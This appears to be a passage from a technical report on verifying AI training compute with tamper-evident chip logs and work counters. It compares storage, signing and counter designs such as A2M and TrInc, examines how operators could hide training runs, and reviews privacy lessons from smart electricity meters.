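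They measured the log volume for each GPU and each training step, meaning one update of the model. The raw kernel data took 10 MB, a more compact format took 420 KB, and a statistical summary took 2.7 KB. At 15 steps per minute, their figure for a large cluster, the compact format produces 105 KB per second per GPU. This is about ten times what Petrie and Aarne assumed, because the kernels are far more frequent, though each takes up less space. An inspector's log might be somewhat larger, since calculating the FLOP of a matrix multiplication requires the sizes of the matrices, which are not among the fields the system is described as recording.

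Training logs compress so well because a training run repeats the same kernels in the same order. *Flare* (2025) reports a similar effect with a standard profiling tool, whose output for one training step on 512 GPUs shrank from 5.5 GB to 451 MB. An operator can compress a hash-chained log this way as long as they can restore the exact bytes that the chip hashed. Those bytes can't be restored from the 2.7 KB summary, which keeps only the number of launches of each kind of kernel and their typical and slowest durations, so the chip itself would have to compute and hash the summary.

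The table compares the main options, assuming that a signed counter reading takes 300 bytes and that the log of job events gets 20 entries a day, as in the example of the imaginary chip.

| Record | On-chip state | One chip, one year | 100,000 chips, one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work counter, read daily | 12–16 bytes | 0.11 MB | 11 GB |
| Log of job events, 200 bytes each | 40 bytes | 1.5 MB | 150 GB |
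| Log of hourly totals, 200 bytes each | 40 bytes | 1.75 MB | 175 GB |
| Kernel statistics (Zhou and colleagues) | 40 bytes | 21 GB | 2,100 TB |
| Kernel log, estimated (Petrie and Aarne) | 40 bytes | 316 GB | 31,600 TB |
| Kernel log, compact (Zhou and colleagues) | 40 bytes | 3.3 TB | 330,000 TB |
| Kernel log, raw (Zhou and colleagues) | 40 bytes | 79 TB | 7,900,000 TB |

The difference in size between the logs is far greater than the difference between the smallest log and a counter. An hourly log takes about 16 times as much space as daily counter readings, but a year of hourly entries from 100,000 chips would still fit on a single small drive. The raw kernel log is 45 million times larger than the hourly one.

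Even the estimated kernel log is affordable compared with the chips. One 30 TB hard disk would hold a year's entries from about 95 chips. The same disk would hold a year's compact logs from Tencent's system for nine chips, a noticeable expense but a small one compared with the price of nine data-center GPUs. The raw version would fill two or three disks per chip every year, and there is little reason to keep it.

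Moving the data from the chip to its server is not a serious obstacle either. Even the raw kernel log is 2.5 MB per second per chip, while Petrie and Aarne put the H100's link to its server at 128 GB per second. Sending all the logs to the inspector would be harder, since 100,000 chips at 10 KB per second each produce 86 TB a day. With a tree, the inspector can collect only the signed roots, about 30 MB for all the chips, and then request the entries it needs.

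### The duty to keep them

*Mycroft* (2025) describes a system at ByteDance that traces communication between GPUs during training. A job on 10,000 GPUs generates about 3 TB of trace data a day, which ByteDance discards after one day because it is no longer useful for finding faults. If a regulator required ByteDance to keep such data for five years, the company would have to store about 5,500 TB for those 10,000 GPUs instead of 3 TB.

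The operator would also have to store the entries more carefully than ordinary diagnostic data. In a plain chain, a disk error that destroys one entry prevents the inspector from checking any of the entries before it, because the next hash can't be computed without the missing entry. Backups would help, but it would take less storage to have the chip hash each entry first and put that hash into the chain. If an entry is later lost, its 32-byte hash is then enough to continue the check, as is already the case in a tree.

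A rule could reduce the burden by letting operators delete some entries after a time. Crosby and Wallach developed a method for this called safe deletion. Each entry has a mark showing whether the operator must keep it, and each node in the tree combines the marks of the entries below it. The operator can replace any branch that has no "keep" mark with a single hash, and the inspector can verify that the branch contained no protected entries. In one test on a log of four million events, keeping only the events from one server removed 98 percent of the events and 95 percent of the tree. An AI chip's log could use the same method to keep job entries for five years and kernel entries for one, but the chip would have to add the marks when it writes the entries.

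### How often to sign

A chip could sign every entry, sign once per batch, or sign only when an inspector asks for a reading. Because the head covers all earlier entries, one signature on it protects the whole log. The signing schedule affects how much signing work the chip does much more than it affects the inspector's ability to detect changes.

Signing takes up most of the processing time, 83.3 percent in Crosby and Wallach's prototype. On one core of an ordinary processor of the time, the prototype handled 1,750 events per second when it signed after every event. They estimated that signing after every sixteenth event would raise this to about 17,000.

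At ten entries per second, a chip that signed every entry would produce 316 million signatures a year. The ECDSA P-384 signatures in Intel's metering feature are 96 bytes long, so these would take up 30 GB, almost a tenth of the estimated kernel log. One signature per minute would take up 50 MB a year, and one per daily reading would take up 35 KB. Signatures for a work counter read daily would also take up 35 KB, so signing a log only on request requires no more signature storage than signing a counter.

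Batches are still useful if the chip might fail. When a chip fails, the head of its hash chain is lost, and the inspector cannot check the entries since the last signature. With daily readings, up to a day of work could be left without proof. Signing hourly would reduce this to an hour and add less than 1 MB a year.

Secure-logging systems for ordinary computers often use message authentication codes, or tags, instead of signatures, because tags are much faster. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of using them. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, stores a tag for every entry, which shows exactly which entry changed but adds 5 percent to storage and 40 percent to running time. QuickLog2 keeps one combined tag for the whole log, so a single change makes the check fail but doesn't show which entry changed. The paper's own system, Nitro,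 keeps a combined tag and periodically saves an encrypted copy of it.

The same secret key makes and checks a tag, so an inspector who could verify the log could also forge a log. An operator accused of cheating could then claim that the inspector forged the log. A chip might use tags internally, but it should sign anything it gives to an outside party.

### Saving the head when the power fails

The head and the sequence counter must survive a power cut, just like the total in a work counter. Several existing devices contain protected counters that can only go up, and a log could use one of these to number its saved heads. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) collects figures for the counters' speed and wear. The last three columns show how long each counter would last at different rates of saving.

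| Device | Time per write | Write limit | 10 per second | Once a minute | Once an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX, a protected area in some processors | 80–250 ms | 1.05 million | 29 hours at best | 2 years | 120 years |
| TPM, a security chip in many computers | About 25 ms | 0.3–1.4 million | 8–39 hours | 7 months–2.7 years | 34–160 years |
| RPMB, a protected area in some flash memory | About 20 ms | 4.3 billion | 13.6 years | Over 8,000 years | Over 400,000 years |

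None of the three devices is practical for saving after every kernel. Two would wear out within two days at ten entries per second. The RPMB would last long enough at that rate, but it can manage only 50 writes per second, and the GPUs in Tencent's cluster launched at least 170 kernels per second. All three could handle hourly entries.

Batching again avoids this problem. Hartono and colleagues wrote software that protects stored data against an attacker who restores an old copy, and it combines many updates into one counter increment. Until the increment is complete, an attacker can still undo the latest updates. With an RPMB, this window lasts up to about 40 milliseconds, so at 1,700 kernels per second about 70 entries would be at risk. They also tested a limit of one increment every 100 milliseconds, which extends the life of the counter but widens the window. The optimized system, which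 also encrypted the data and ran inside SGX, reached 83 percent of normal throughput in a database benchmark with a simulated counter.

A purpose-built chip could avoid most of this wear by saving the head with a capacitor, as with the work counter. But the log depends on the capacitor more than the counter does, because a chip can round up an unsaved work total but not an unsaved hash. If the chip lost its latest head, it could only return to an older one and record the gap in a new entry.

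### How much logging slows the chip

The published measurements cover two different costs, collecting the entries and protecting them. No system in these studies does both on an AI chip.

Collecting kernel data does not have to slow training much. Zhou and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 2 percent for their whole system, while PyTorch Profiler, a common general-purpose tool, slowed the same training by 20 to 44 percent and eventually ran out of memory. *A Distributed View from a Single GPU* (2026) reports an overhead of less than 4 percent for recording the timing and communication of training jobs on 8 to 64 GPUs, and a higher overhead for also copying the data that the GPUs exchanged. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026) reports a slowdown of only 0.22 percent, but this is hard to tell from noise because the test covered six training steps on two GPUs and had a variation of 2.67 percent.

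All of these tools run as software on the operator's server and don't protect their output from the operator. The best evidence of how much protection slows a server comes from ordinary servers, where secure logs record what programs ask the operating system to do. *The HitchHiker's Guide to High-Assurance System Observability Protection with Efficient Permission Switches* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested three widely used server programs. Plain logging slowed them by 4.2 to 13.8 percent. When the system protected each entry before letting the program continue, the slowdown rose to between 15.4 and 52.6 percent.

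Their own system protects entries in batches, at most about a millisecond after the program generates them. It slowed programs by about 6 percent on average, with 1.8 percent for those that generate few entries and 9.9 percent for those that generate many. Zhao and colleagues instead measured the processor time that logging takes as a percentage of the program's own. For QuickLog2, this ranged from 15.9 to 895.1 percent.

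These figures probably overstate the problem for AI chips. The server programs produced 78,500 to 102,000 entries per second, at least 46 times as many as the busiest GPUs in Tencent's cluster. The servers also logged entries on the same processors that ran the programs, whereas an AI chip could have a separate circuit for logging. The basic SHA-256 circuit described above would take about 1.1 microseconds to hash a 1 KB entry. Even if the chip stopped for each hash, 1,700 entries per second would take less than 0.2 percent of its time.

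The chip's designer must also decide what happens when entries arrive faster than the server can store them. Zhao and colleagues found that under heavy load, the systems they compared with Nitro lost between 31 and 98 percent of their entries. When a log is used to find faults, losing some entries may be better than stopping the work. But if an AI chip's log dropped entries under load, the operator could lose entries on purpose by flooding the log with tiny kernels or slowing down the disk. If the log is meant for inspection, the chip should wait until there is room for the next entry, and a slow disk would then slow down the operator's own work.

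## What can be left out of each record

An operator who wants to hide a training run may not have to falsify anything, because leaving the run out of the record can be enough. Suppose the operator of the imaginary chip is willing to declare training run A but not runs B and C. Run B and its test are entries 15 and 16 of the day's log, and run C is the last two entries, 19 and 20. The record could end up incomplete in six ways:

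- Selective deletion: the operator removes entries 15 and 16 and presents the other eighteen as the complete log.
- Truncation: the operator stops at entry 18 and presents the head from that moment as the latest one.
- Loss of the whole record: the chip disappears, or the disk that holds the entries fails.
- Events never recorded: run B uses a part of the chip that the meter doesn't cover.
- Return to an earlier state: after run B, the operator restores an old copy of the chip's permanent memory, and the chip continues from there.
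- Different histories: one inspector receives all twenty entries, and another receives a version without run C.

After a truncation, the chip still holds the true head and will sign it if an inspector asks, but returning the chip to an earlier state removes the true head from the chip as well.

The table shows which omissions an inspector would notice. A reading or a head is "fresh" if the chip signed it together with the inspector's latest nonce.

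| Omission | Work counter, fresh reading | Log, old signed head | Log, fresh signed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective deletion | Impossible | Noticed | Noticed |
| Truncation | Impossible | Missed | Noticed |
| Loss of the whole record | Noticed if the chip is on a register | Noticed if the chip is on a register | Noticed if the chip is on a register |
| Events never recorded | Missed | Missed | Missed |
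| Return to an earlier state | Noticed only while the total is below the last reading | Noticed if the inspector has a head from after that state | Noticed if the inspector has a head from after that state |
| Different histories | Impossible without restoring old memory | Noticed only if inspectors compare heads | Impossible without restoring old memory |

The log is better than the counter at revealing that an operator has restored old memory. Suppose the chip's total is 9,335.14 × 10^18 FLOP at midnight, when the operator copies its memory. At noon an inspector reads 9,345.00. The operator then restores the midnight copy and does another 15 × 10^18 FLOP, which brings the total to 9,350.14. At the next reading the inspector sees a rise of 5.14, which doesn't look suspicious. With a log, the new entries would continue from the midnight head. The inspector would reject the new chain because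 it would not contain the head that the chip signed at noon. Neither record reveals the restoration if the operator made the copy after the last reading.

### The case for the counter

The argument that an operator can't edit a work counter has four premises:

1. The chip adds every operation to the total.
2. The total is one number, with no separate parts for separate jobs.
3. The total can't fall.
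4. Each reading contains the current total.

If all four are true, the difference between two readings includes all the work the chip did between them. The operator can't remove the 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP of run B and leave the 12.96 × 10^18 of run A, because the chip doesn't store them separately. The operator could hide run B only by lowering the total, which the chip doesn't allow.

*Virtual Monotonic Counters and Count-Limited Objects*, by Sarmenta, van Dijk and colleagues, sets a strict standard for a counter that can't fall. No command or series of commands may return it to an earlier value, and tampering must at least be detectable, even if the attacker owns the hardware.

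The weakest premise is that the chip adds every operation to the total. A meter can correctly count everything that reaches it and still miss work that bypasses it. For example, run B might use integer arithmetic on a chip whose meter counts only floating-point operations. The day's total would then rise by 22.26 × 10^18 FLOP instead of 25.14 × 10^18, the same reading as if the chip had stood idle from 14:30 to 16:30. The powered-up time would also match, since the chip had power in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the inspector would need evidence from outside the record, such as measurements of the chip's electricity use.

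A chip that disappears is a different problem, because the inspector can't read its total, even if that total is accurate. Chips could disappear on a large scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million NVIDIA H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's total compute. An H100 has about the same 16-bit peak rate as the imaginary chip. If all 660,000 worked at the imaginary chip's pace, they would do about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP a day, although so many smuggled chips are unlikely to be working on one model.

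### Charging unread chips at their peak rate

An inspector can remove the incentive to lose a chip by assuming that any chip it can't read has been working at its peak rate since the last reading. The imaginary chip would be charged as follows if it went unread for 90 days:

10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds × 90 days = 7.8 × 10^21 FLOP

At its usual pace, the chip would have done 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP in that time. The charge is 3.4 times as high, so an operator close to a compute limit would do better to let the inspector read the chip. The peak rate has to be the highest the chip can reach in any number format the rule counts, because otherwise the operator could do more work than the charge covers.

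*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) applies similar reasoning in what it calls compute accounting. The data-center operator adds up its declared and verified compute use and compares the sum with the most its chips could have done. If the difference is too small for a violation, the operator has shown that it complied.

The charge can penalize honest operators. Peak-rate charges reach the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 115,700 chip-days. An operator with 100,000 chips would reach it if about 1.2 percent of them went unread for 100 days. Frequent readings reduce the problem, and so does a rule that ends the charge when the operator hands over a broken chip. If a chip failed soon after a daily reading and the operator delivered it three days later, the charge would be about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP. If the operator doesn't hand over the chip, the charge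 should continue, because the chip could still be working somewhere else.

The same method doesn't work well when a meter misses some of the work. The imaginary chip could do 86.4 × 10^18 FLOP a day at its peak rate, and its meter records 25.14 × 10^18. If the inspector treated the difference as possible hidden work, every honest chip would appear to have more hidden work than declared work. The peak-rate charge is therefore useful only when the inspector trusts the meters of the chips it can read.

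Counters and logs also both need a complete list of chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* limits the conclusions of compute accounting to the computing clusters being accounted for. In the discussion of *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft proposal for verifying compute use without trusting the chips, one objection was that a government and its companies could build data centers that the verifier doesn't know about. In reply, this was acknowledged as a very important problem but treated as out of scope. According to *OHGOOD: a coordination body for compute governance*, the researcher Yonadav Shavit included a directory of chip owners in his plan for enforcing rules on large training runs, because he considered it necessary for confidence that developers report all their training.

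### What a hash chain protects

Deleting entries from the middle of a hash chain breaks it. If the operator removes entries 15 and 16, the recomputed head won't match the signed one, just as it wouldn't if an entry had been altered. The entry numbers will also jump from 14 to 17. Renumbering wouldn't help, because it would change the data that the chip hashed.

Truncation leaves the chain intact. Entries 1 to 18 and the hash after entry 18 are genuine, and so is the chip's signature if it signed that hash at 19:10. None of these entries depends on later ones, so an inspector who accepts that hash as the head of the chain has no reason to suspect that run C took place.

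To expose the truncation, the chip has to keep either the head or the sequence counter in protected memory and sign it together with the inspector's nonce. The counter is enough because if the chip signs that it has written twenty entries, a log of eighteen is incomplete.

Suppose a disk error destroys entries 15 and 16 but leaves the log's head and the two entries' hashes, so the inspector can still check the rest of the log. The inspector knows that two entries are missing and, from the entries on either side, that they cover 14:30 to 17:00. At its peak rate, the chip could have done 9.0 × 10^18 FLOP in that time. It actually did 3.06 × 10^18, but the inspector can't learn this, or what the work was for, from the hashes. A work counter could supply the amount of work, but not its purpose.

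### "Still running" entries

A sequence counter exposes missing entries only if the chip wrote them in the first place. If the operator finds a way to switch off both the meter and the log for two hours while the chip keeps calculating, the first entry after they come back on gets the next number, and the sequence has no gap.

The chip can make such an outage visible by writing a "still running" entry every ten minutes, whether or not it has any work. A full day would have 144 of these entries, and a two-hour outage would leave twelve missing. With a work counter, the same outage would only make the day's total smaller, as if the chip had been less busy. The entries would take little storage, about 10.5 MB per chip per year at 200 bytes each.

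They also reduce how much work the inspector has to assume when records are missing. If the log shows that the outage lasted two hours, the inspector can count those two hours at the peak rate, which gives 7.2 × 10^18 FLOP. If the inspector knew only that the meter had been off at some point during the day, it would have to count up to 86.4 × 10^18 FLOP.

The operator could say that the chip had no power during the gap. The inspector could then at least check the time of the gap against other evidence, such as the logs of other chips in the same server. Regular entries don't help if work bypasses a meter that is still on, because the chip will keep reporting that it is running and idle.

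Entries at regular intervals depend on a trustworthy clock, which the chip may not have. The inspector could instead send a new nonce every ten minutes and note when each answer arrives. This needs a constant connection to every chip, and a network failure would look the same as an outage at the chip.

### Attested append-only memory

Computer scientists have studied these omissions for other purposes, mainly to stop a faulty server from giving different answers to different users, which they call equivocation. *Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a storage server with two clients. Client A makes a change, client B makes another, and client A makes a third. When client B asks for the history, the server leaves off the third change. Client B continues from the shorter history, so the clients now have different versions. Each version is internally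 consistent, so neither client notices unless they compare the two.

Their solution, known as A2M, is a log inside a small trusted module. The server can add entries to this log but can't change or replace them. The module gives each entry a sequence number and computes a running hash:

d_n = h(n ‖ x_n ‖ d_(n-1))

Here x_n is entry number n, h is the hash function, and d_0 is 0. This is a hash chain that also includes the sequence number in each step. The module has five operations:

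- **Append** adds an entry and gives it the next number.
- **Lookup** returns a signed answer about a particular number. The answer contains the entry or states that the number is unused, skipped or forgotten.
- **End** returns the latest entry, signed together with the user's nonce.
- **Truncate** deletes all entries below a chosen number.
- **Advance** skips to a higher number.

"End" solves the two-client problem. Client B sends a nonce, receives the true latest entry with its running hash, and detects that the server's history is too short. An inspector could detect the truncation of run C in the same way.

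Despite its name, the "truncate" operation removes the oldest entries, to free up the module's limited memory. Afterwards, the module will sign a statement that it has deleted those entries, so the server can't claim they never existed.

A chip that keeps records for an inspector should probably leave out the "advance" operation, which lets the server supply its own hash in place of the previous one. Chun and colleagues point out that two logs with the same latest hash may therefore have different earlier entries. That was acceptable for their purposes, but an inspector relies on the latest hash to rule out any change to earlier entries.

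The module could go in a separate trusted service, an isolated program, a virtual machine, the software that manages virtual machines, or dedicated hardware. All five can withstand an outsider who breaks into the server's software, but only the separate service and the dedicated hardware can withstand a malicious operator, which is the relevant threat for AI chips.

### TrInc builds the log from a counter and a key

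A2M needs trusted memory for its entries. Two years later, Levin, Douceur and colleagues, in *TrInc*, showed that a counter and a key are enough. Their device can sit in an untrusted computer, and it records a log entry like this:

1. The computer sends the device a hash of the new entry and asks for a new counter value.
2. The device checks that the new value isn't lower than the current one.
3. It signs a statement containing its identity, the counter's identity, the old value, the new value and the hash.
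4. It sets the counter to the new value and returns the statement.

The computer keeps the entry and the signed statement on an ordinary disk. For entry 17 of the imaginary chip's log, the statement would show that the counter went from 16 to 17. The device will never sign another statement for that step, so the operator can't replace the entry later.

To check the log, the inspector sends a nonce. The device signs it without raising the counter, in a statement that gives both the old and the new value as 20. The inspector then knows there must be twenty entries and asks for the signed statement for each. If the operator has deleted entries 15 and 16, no other statements can cover the steps from 14 to 16. If the operator has dropped run C, the steps from 18 to 20 are missing.

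The device doesn't need to store a head, because every entry has its own signature. Needing a signature for each entry is also the design's main disadvantage compared with a hash chain, where one signature protects all earlier entries. A second counter marks the oldest entry the computer still has to keep, which replaces A2M's "truncate" operation.

Levin and colleagues also show that the device could hardly be simpler. To sign n different statements, it needs at least log2(n) bits of memory. With less, it would have fewer than n states and would have to sign two statements in the same state. It would then have no record of signing the first, and the operator could get it to sign a contradictory one. For a year's log at ten entries per second, the minimum is only 29 bits of memory.

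They tested both designs on the same smartcard. The table gives the average times in milliseconds.

| Operation | TrInc | A2M |
|---|---|---|
| Add an entry | 187.60 | 551.93 |
| Look up a stored entry | 0.0122 | 304.14 |
| Prove which entry is the latest | 162.31 | 294.16 |
| Discard the oldest entries | 187.94 | 28.99 |

TrInc adds entries almost three times as fast as A2M because it writes less to the card's memory. TrInc's lookups are fast because the computer reads the entry and its signed statement from its own memory, without using the card. A2M is faster only at discarding entries, because it postpones the signature until somebody asks for one of the discarded entries.

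The smartcard could add about five entries per second, which is too slow to log every kernel, but newer hardware is much faster. In *TNIC* (2025), Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues put counters and keys into a programmable network card, which produced a signed statement in 23 microseconds. Most of that time went into moving data to and from the card. They also rebuilt A2M with a log of 100 million entries in ordinary memory. In this test, which simulated the card's delays, adding an entry took 6.34 microseconds, a rate of about 158,000 entries per second. That is over 90 times the rate at which the busiest GPUs in Tencent's cluster launched kernels.

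A version for inspectors would be slower than TNIC, because TNIC uses secret keys that both sides share and the chip would need digital signatures. On Levin and colleagues' smartcard, switching from shared keys to signatures raised the time per statement from 129 to 230 milliseconds.

### Log or counter?

*Vivisecting the Dissection* (Bessani, Correia and colleagues, 2023) surveys the design of trusted components and calls the choice between a log and a counter one of the most fundamental. The main difference it describes is that a log component like A2M needs much more protected memory than a counter component like TrInc.

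*Classifying Trusted Hardware via Unidirectional Communication* (Ben-David and Nayak, 2021) puts A2M and TrInc in the same theoretical class. Both stop a party from sending conflicting messages but don't guarantee that a message arrives.

TrInc's counter is a sequence counter, which numbers the entries of a log. In the terms used here, A2M and TrInc are therefore both ways of building an itemized log, and this debate is separate from the choice between a work counter and an itemized log. A complete set of signed statements numbered 1 to 20 proves that no entry is missing, but not how much work any entry represents.

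Levin and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in BitTorrent, a file-sharing network in which users exchange pieces of a file. Some users download faster by hiding pieces they already have. In one design, a user's device would sign the number of pieces received and a list of them. A dishonest user could receive piece A from Alice and send her a signed list containing only A. After receiving B from Bob and C from Charlie, the same user could send them both a signed list of two pieces, B and C. The count never goes down, so it doesn't reveal that A is missing from the second list. The solution was to include the latest piece in each signed statement, so that every piece needs its own statement.

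On an AI chip, the operator could instead understate the work in an entry. Entry 19 represents 4.32 × 10^18 FLOP of run C. If the operator's server supplied the figures, it could report 0.36 × 10^18 FLOP and label the work as answering users. The log would still have twenty entries, with valid signatures and no gaps. To prevent this, the chip's own meter has to fill in the amount before the chip hashes the entry.

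The number of entries would measure work only if every entry stood for the same amount. If the chip wrote an entry after every 10^18 FLOP, the sequence counter would also serve as a coarse work counter. The imaginary chip's day would produce 25 entries, with 0.14 × 10^18 FLOP left over.

### Many counters from one log

Sarmenta and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, building many counters from a log and a single trusted counter. The TPM security chip they used was required to provide only four counters, and the computer could increase only one of them between restarts.

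In their scheme, a server manages counters for many users. Whenever a user increases a counter, the TPM raises its own counter by one and signs a certificate that names the user's counter. The value of Alice's counter is the TPM's number at her last increase. Suppose this was 93 and the TPM has now reached 100. To prove that 93 is still correct, the server must show her every certificate from 93 to 100 and a fresh signed statement that the TPM is at 100. If Alice had also increased her counter at 97, the server could hide this only by withholding certificate 97, and she would notice the gap.

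Several AI chips in one server could share one protected counter to number their log entries. But to check one chip, the inspector would need to see every chip's entries.

van Dijk, Rhodes and colleagues, in *Offline Untrusted Storage with Immediate Detection of Forking and Replay Attacks*, built a fuller version with a real TPM. The TPM allowed only one increase every 2.15 seconds. This would be enough to number hourly entries from about 1,600 AI chips.

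They also describe what happens if the power fails after the TPM raises its counter but before the server saves the certificate. Users will notice the gap, but because the missing certificate could belong to anyone, none of them can be sure their own counter is still correct. They can recover its value only if all of their devices communicate and agree on what it last was. If AI chips shared a counter, one lost entry could likewise cast doubt on every chip's records.

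### When missing entries count against the operator

An honest operator can also lose entries. Levin and colleagues consider a power failure that occurs after the device has raised its counter but before the computer has saved the signed statement. The failure leaves a gap that looks like an attempt to hide something.

Their device therefore keeps copies of its latest statements, perhaps ten, which the computer can retrieve after a restart. The device saves each statement before it raises the counter. When it starts up, it deletes any saved statement with a number higher than the counter. Without this deletion, an operator could cut the power at the right moment and obtain two different statements with the same number.

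If an AI chip kept copies in this way, a power failure would no longer be a good excuse for a missing entry. An inspector could reasonably hold the gap against the operator if the rules required the operator to keep the entry and the chip's signed sequence counter proved that it had existed. Without the copies, the rules would have to allow for some accidental losses.

The harder decision is how severe the consequences of a gap should be. In some of the systems that Bessani and colleagues describe, participants accept nothing that comes after a gap. If a server withholds statement 47, the others accept its statements up to 46 and ignore the rest. This is effective against cheating, but if the same rule applied to an AI chip, one disk error could invalidate years of good records.

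Operators with something to hide could exploit an inspector who always excused lost entries. Levin and colleagues saw a similar problem when they tested their system with 23 BitTorrent users and one seeder, a computer that has the complete file. One user hid pieces, and the other users refused to send it more until it admitted having them. The seeder continued to serve everybody, because otherwise an honest user with a damaged disk could never replace lost pieces. The cheating user got 73 percent of its pieces from the seeder, compared with an average of 11 percent for the others. It still took 27 percent longer than they did to download the file, but it would have done much worse without the seeder.

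Charging the gap at the peak rate is a reasonable compromise, because the rest of the log would remain valid.

Such a charge also changes the operator's incentives. Sarmenta and colleagues note that their scheme can't stop someone from destroying a counter, but they don't consider this a serious problem for digital payments. A user who destroys the counter loses the money that depends on it. An operator with a secret training run, however, may want to destroy the record. The peak-rate charge makes this unattractive if the rule limits total compute. If the rule prohibits a particular kind of training, the operator may willingly accept the charge.

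## What each record reveals to auditors

An auditor can combine a record with what they already know, so disclosure means everything they can infer from the two together. If K is the auditor's prior knowledge and R is the record, the record discloses something about a fact X whenever P(X | K, R), the probability of X given both, differs from P(X | K).

An auditor can use the imaginary chip's daily reading to estimate how long it spent training. Suppose the auditor knows that the chip does 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP per hour when it trains a model and at most 0.36 × 10^18 when it does anything else. If the counter rises by 25.14 × 10^18 FLOP in one day, the chip must have trained for between 15.3 and 17.5 hours. The true figure is 15.8 hours. An auditor who didn't know the two hourly rates would learn much less from the same reading.

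### From one number to a load curve

If every day resembled this one, a reading once a year would give the inspector a single number of about 9.2 × 10^21 FLOP. Readings every minute would give much more. These are some of them from around training run B:

| Time of reading | Lifetime total (10^18 FLOP) | Rise in the last minute (10^18 FLOP) | Share of peak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:29 | 9,324.400 | 0 | 0% |
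| 14:30 | 9,324.400 | 0 | 0% |
| 14:31 | 9,324.424 | 0.024 | 40% |
| 14:32 | 9,324.448 | 0.024 | 40% |
| … | … | … | … |
| 16:30 | 9,327.280 | 0.024 | 40% |
| 16:31 | 9,327.286 | 0.006 | 10% |

The inspector can see that the chip started heavy work at 14:30, kept a steady pace for two hours and then switched to something lighter. Entries 14 to 16 of the itemized log contain the same information, plus the names. If 4,000 chips all pause at 03:00 and resume at 03:10, the inspector can also infer that they are probably working on the same training run and add up their work.

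If an inspector reads a counter every minute, the readings are in effect an interval log kept by the inspector rather than the operator. At 300 bytes per reading, a year of minute readings from one chip takes up 158 MB, about 90 times as much as the log of hourly totals. An operator might prefer the hourly log because it is less detailed and its entries can stay on the operator's disks.

| Reading interval | Readings per year | What the inspector sees of the imaginary chip | Most the chip can do between readings (FLOP) |
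|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 526,000 | Every start, stop and pause | 6 × 10^16 |
| 1 hour | 8,766 | Busy and quiet hours, with short pauses blurred | 3.6 × 10^18 |
| 1 day | 365 | Roughly how long it trained each day | 8.6 × 10^19 |
| 1 year | 1 | The average rate for the year | 3.2 × 10^22 |

Readings every second could even show the timing of individual training steps, which took four seconds each at the 15 steps per minute measured on Tencent's cluster.

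### Evidence from electricity meters

Electricity companies have already moved from reading a household's cumulative meter about once a month to recording its consumption at short intervals with smart meters. Researchers have therefore been able to test how much the interval affects what the records reveal.

For *Private Memoirs of a Smart Meter* (2010), Molina-Markham, Shenoy and colleagues recorded the total power use of three homes every second for two months. They grouped similar patterns with standard statistical software and matched them to activities using diaries that the residents kept for at least three days. In the data from one breakfast, they could pick out the stove, the coffee maker, the toaster and two computer screens. When they averaged the same data over 30 seconds, it showed little about individual appliances.

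They also estimated how often someone would have to read a meter to learn private details about a household. Readings every hour or every minute might show whether a person on sick leave was at home, or whether the residents slept through the night. Finding out whether somebody left late for work would take readings every minute, and telling a hot breakfast from a cold one would take readings every second. These estimates are the researchers' judgments, and three homes are too few to give an error rate.

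A much larger study suggests that some facts can be inferred even from very coarse readings. *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2026) used a year of data at 15-minute intervals from Austrian households, 1,208 of which had complete enough records. The researchers trained software to predict eight characteristics, such as the size of the home, from any single week of data, then repeated the test with longer intervals, up to a single total for the week.

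They scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For predicting whether a household had heat-pump heating, lived in an apartment or had a large home, the score fell from about 0.65 with 15-minute readings to roughly 0.36 with longer intervals. Most of the drop came between hourly and daily readings. Hourly readings were almost as revealing as 15-minute ones, and weekly totals almost as revealing as daily ones. The small difference between daily and weekly totals may partly reflect the method, since the researchers took their statistical features from earlier work on 30-minute data.

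The size of a home affects its consumption all the time, so the software could still predict it fairly well from coarse data. Swimming pools were harder to detect without detailed readings, because the software relied on short-term changes in consumption to find them. Even with 15-minute data, its pool predictions were right for 81 percent of households, compared with about 73 percent for always guessing "no pool".

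AI chips probably follow the same pattern. Infrequent readings would hide short events, such as a failed run or a two-hour experiment, but would still reveal lasting facts, such as how heavily an operator uses its chips and how fast its total compute is growing.

### The same readings in court

The interval between readings has also mattered in law. In *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), a US federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, ruled on a city that recorded residents' electricity use every 15 minutes, stored the data for up to three years and didn't let anyone opt out. The court held that this was a search under the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. But it found the search reasonable because the city's utility collected the data to run the grid and would not give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The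 court warned that its conclusion could change if a city collected data at shorter intervals.

The court did not test what 15-minute data reveal, because at that stage it had to accept the residents' allegations as true, including the claim that the data showed which appliances they used and when. An earlier study by Eibl and Engel, which Radovanovic and colleagues summarize, found that 15-minute intervals already hid most appliances other than lighting. The ruling also relied heavily on the special legal protection of the home, so it may not help a company that objects to readings from its data center.

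Electricity readings collected for billing can be reused for other purposes, as a case in Sacramento shows. According to the digital-rights group EFF, which represented the plaintiffs, the local electricity company searched the records of all 650,000 customers for police who were looking for cannabis growers. It analyzed hourly data and passed on more than 33,000 tips. A California court ruled that this violated a state privacy law but dismissed a separate claim under the state constitution. Rules for AI chips would likewise have to limit who can obtain the readings and for what purpose, as well as how often the inspector takes them.

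### What chip data can give away

People can learn something about a chip's workload without access to its counters. Monfared and colleagues timed how quickly GPUs solved computational puzzles while also running language models. On an NVIDIA T4, the puzzles took longer alongside a small model occupying about 2 GB of memory, and longer still alongside one occupying about 9 GB. On an H100, puzzles based on matrix multiplication slowed most when the model made heavy use of the tensor cores.

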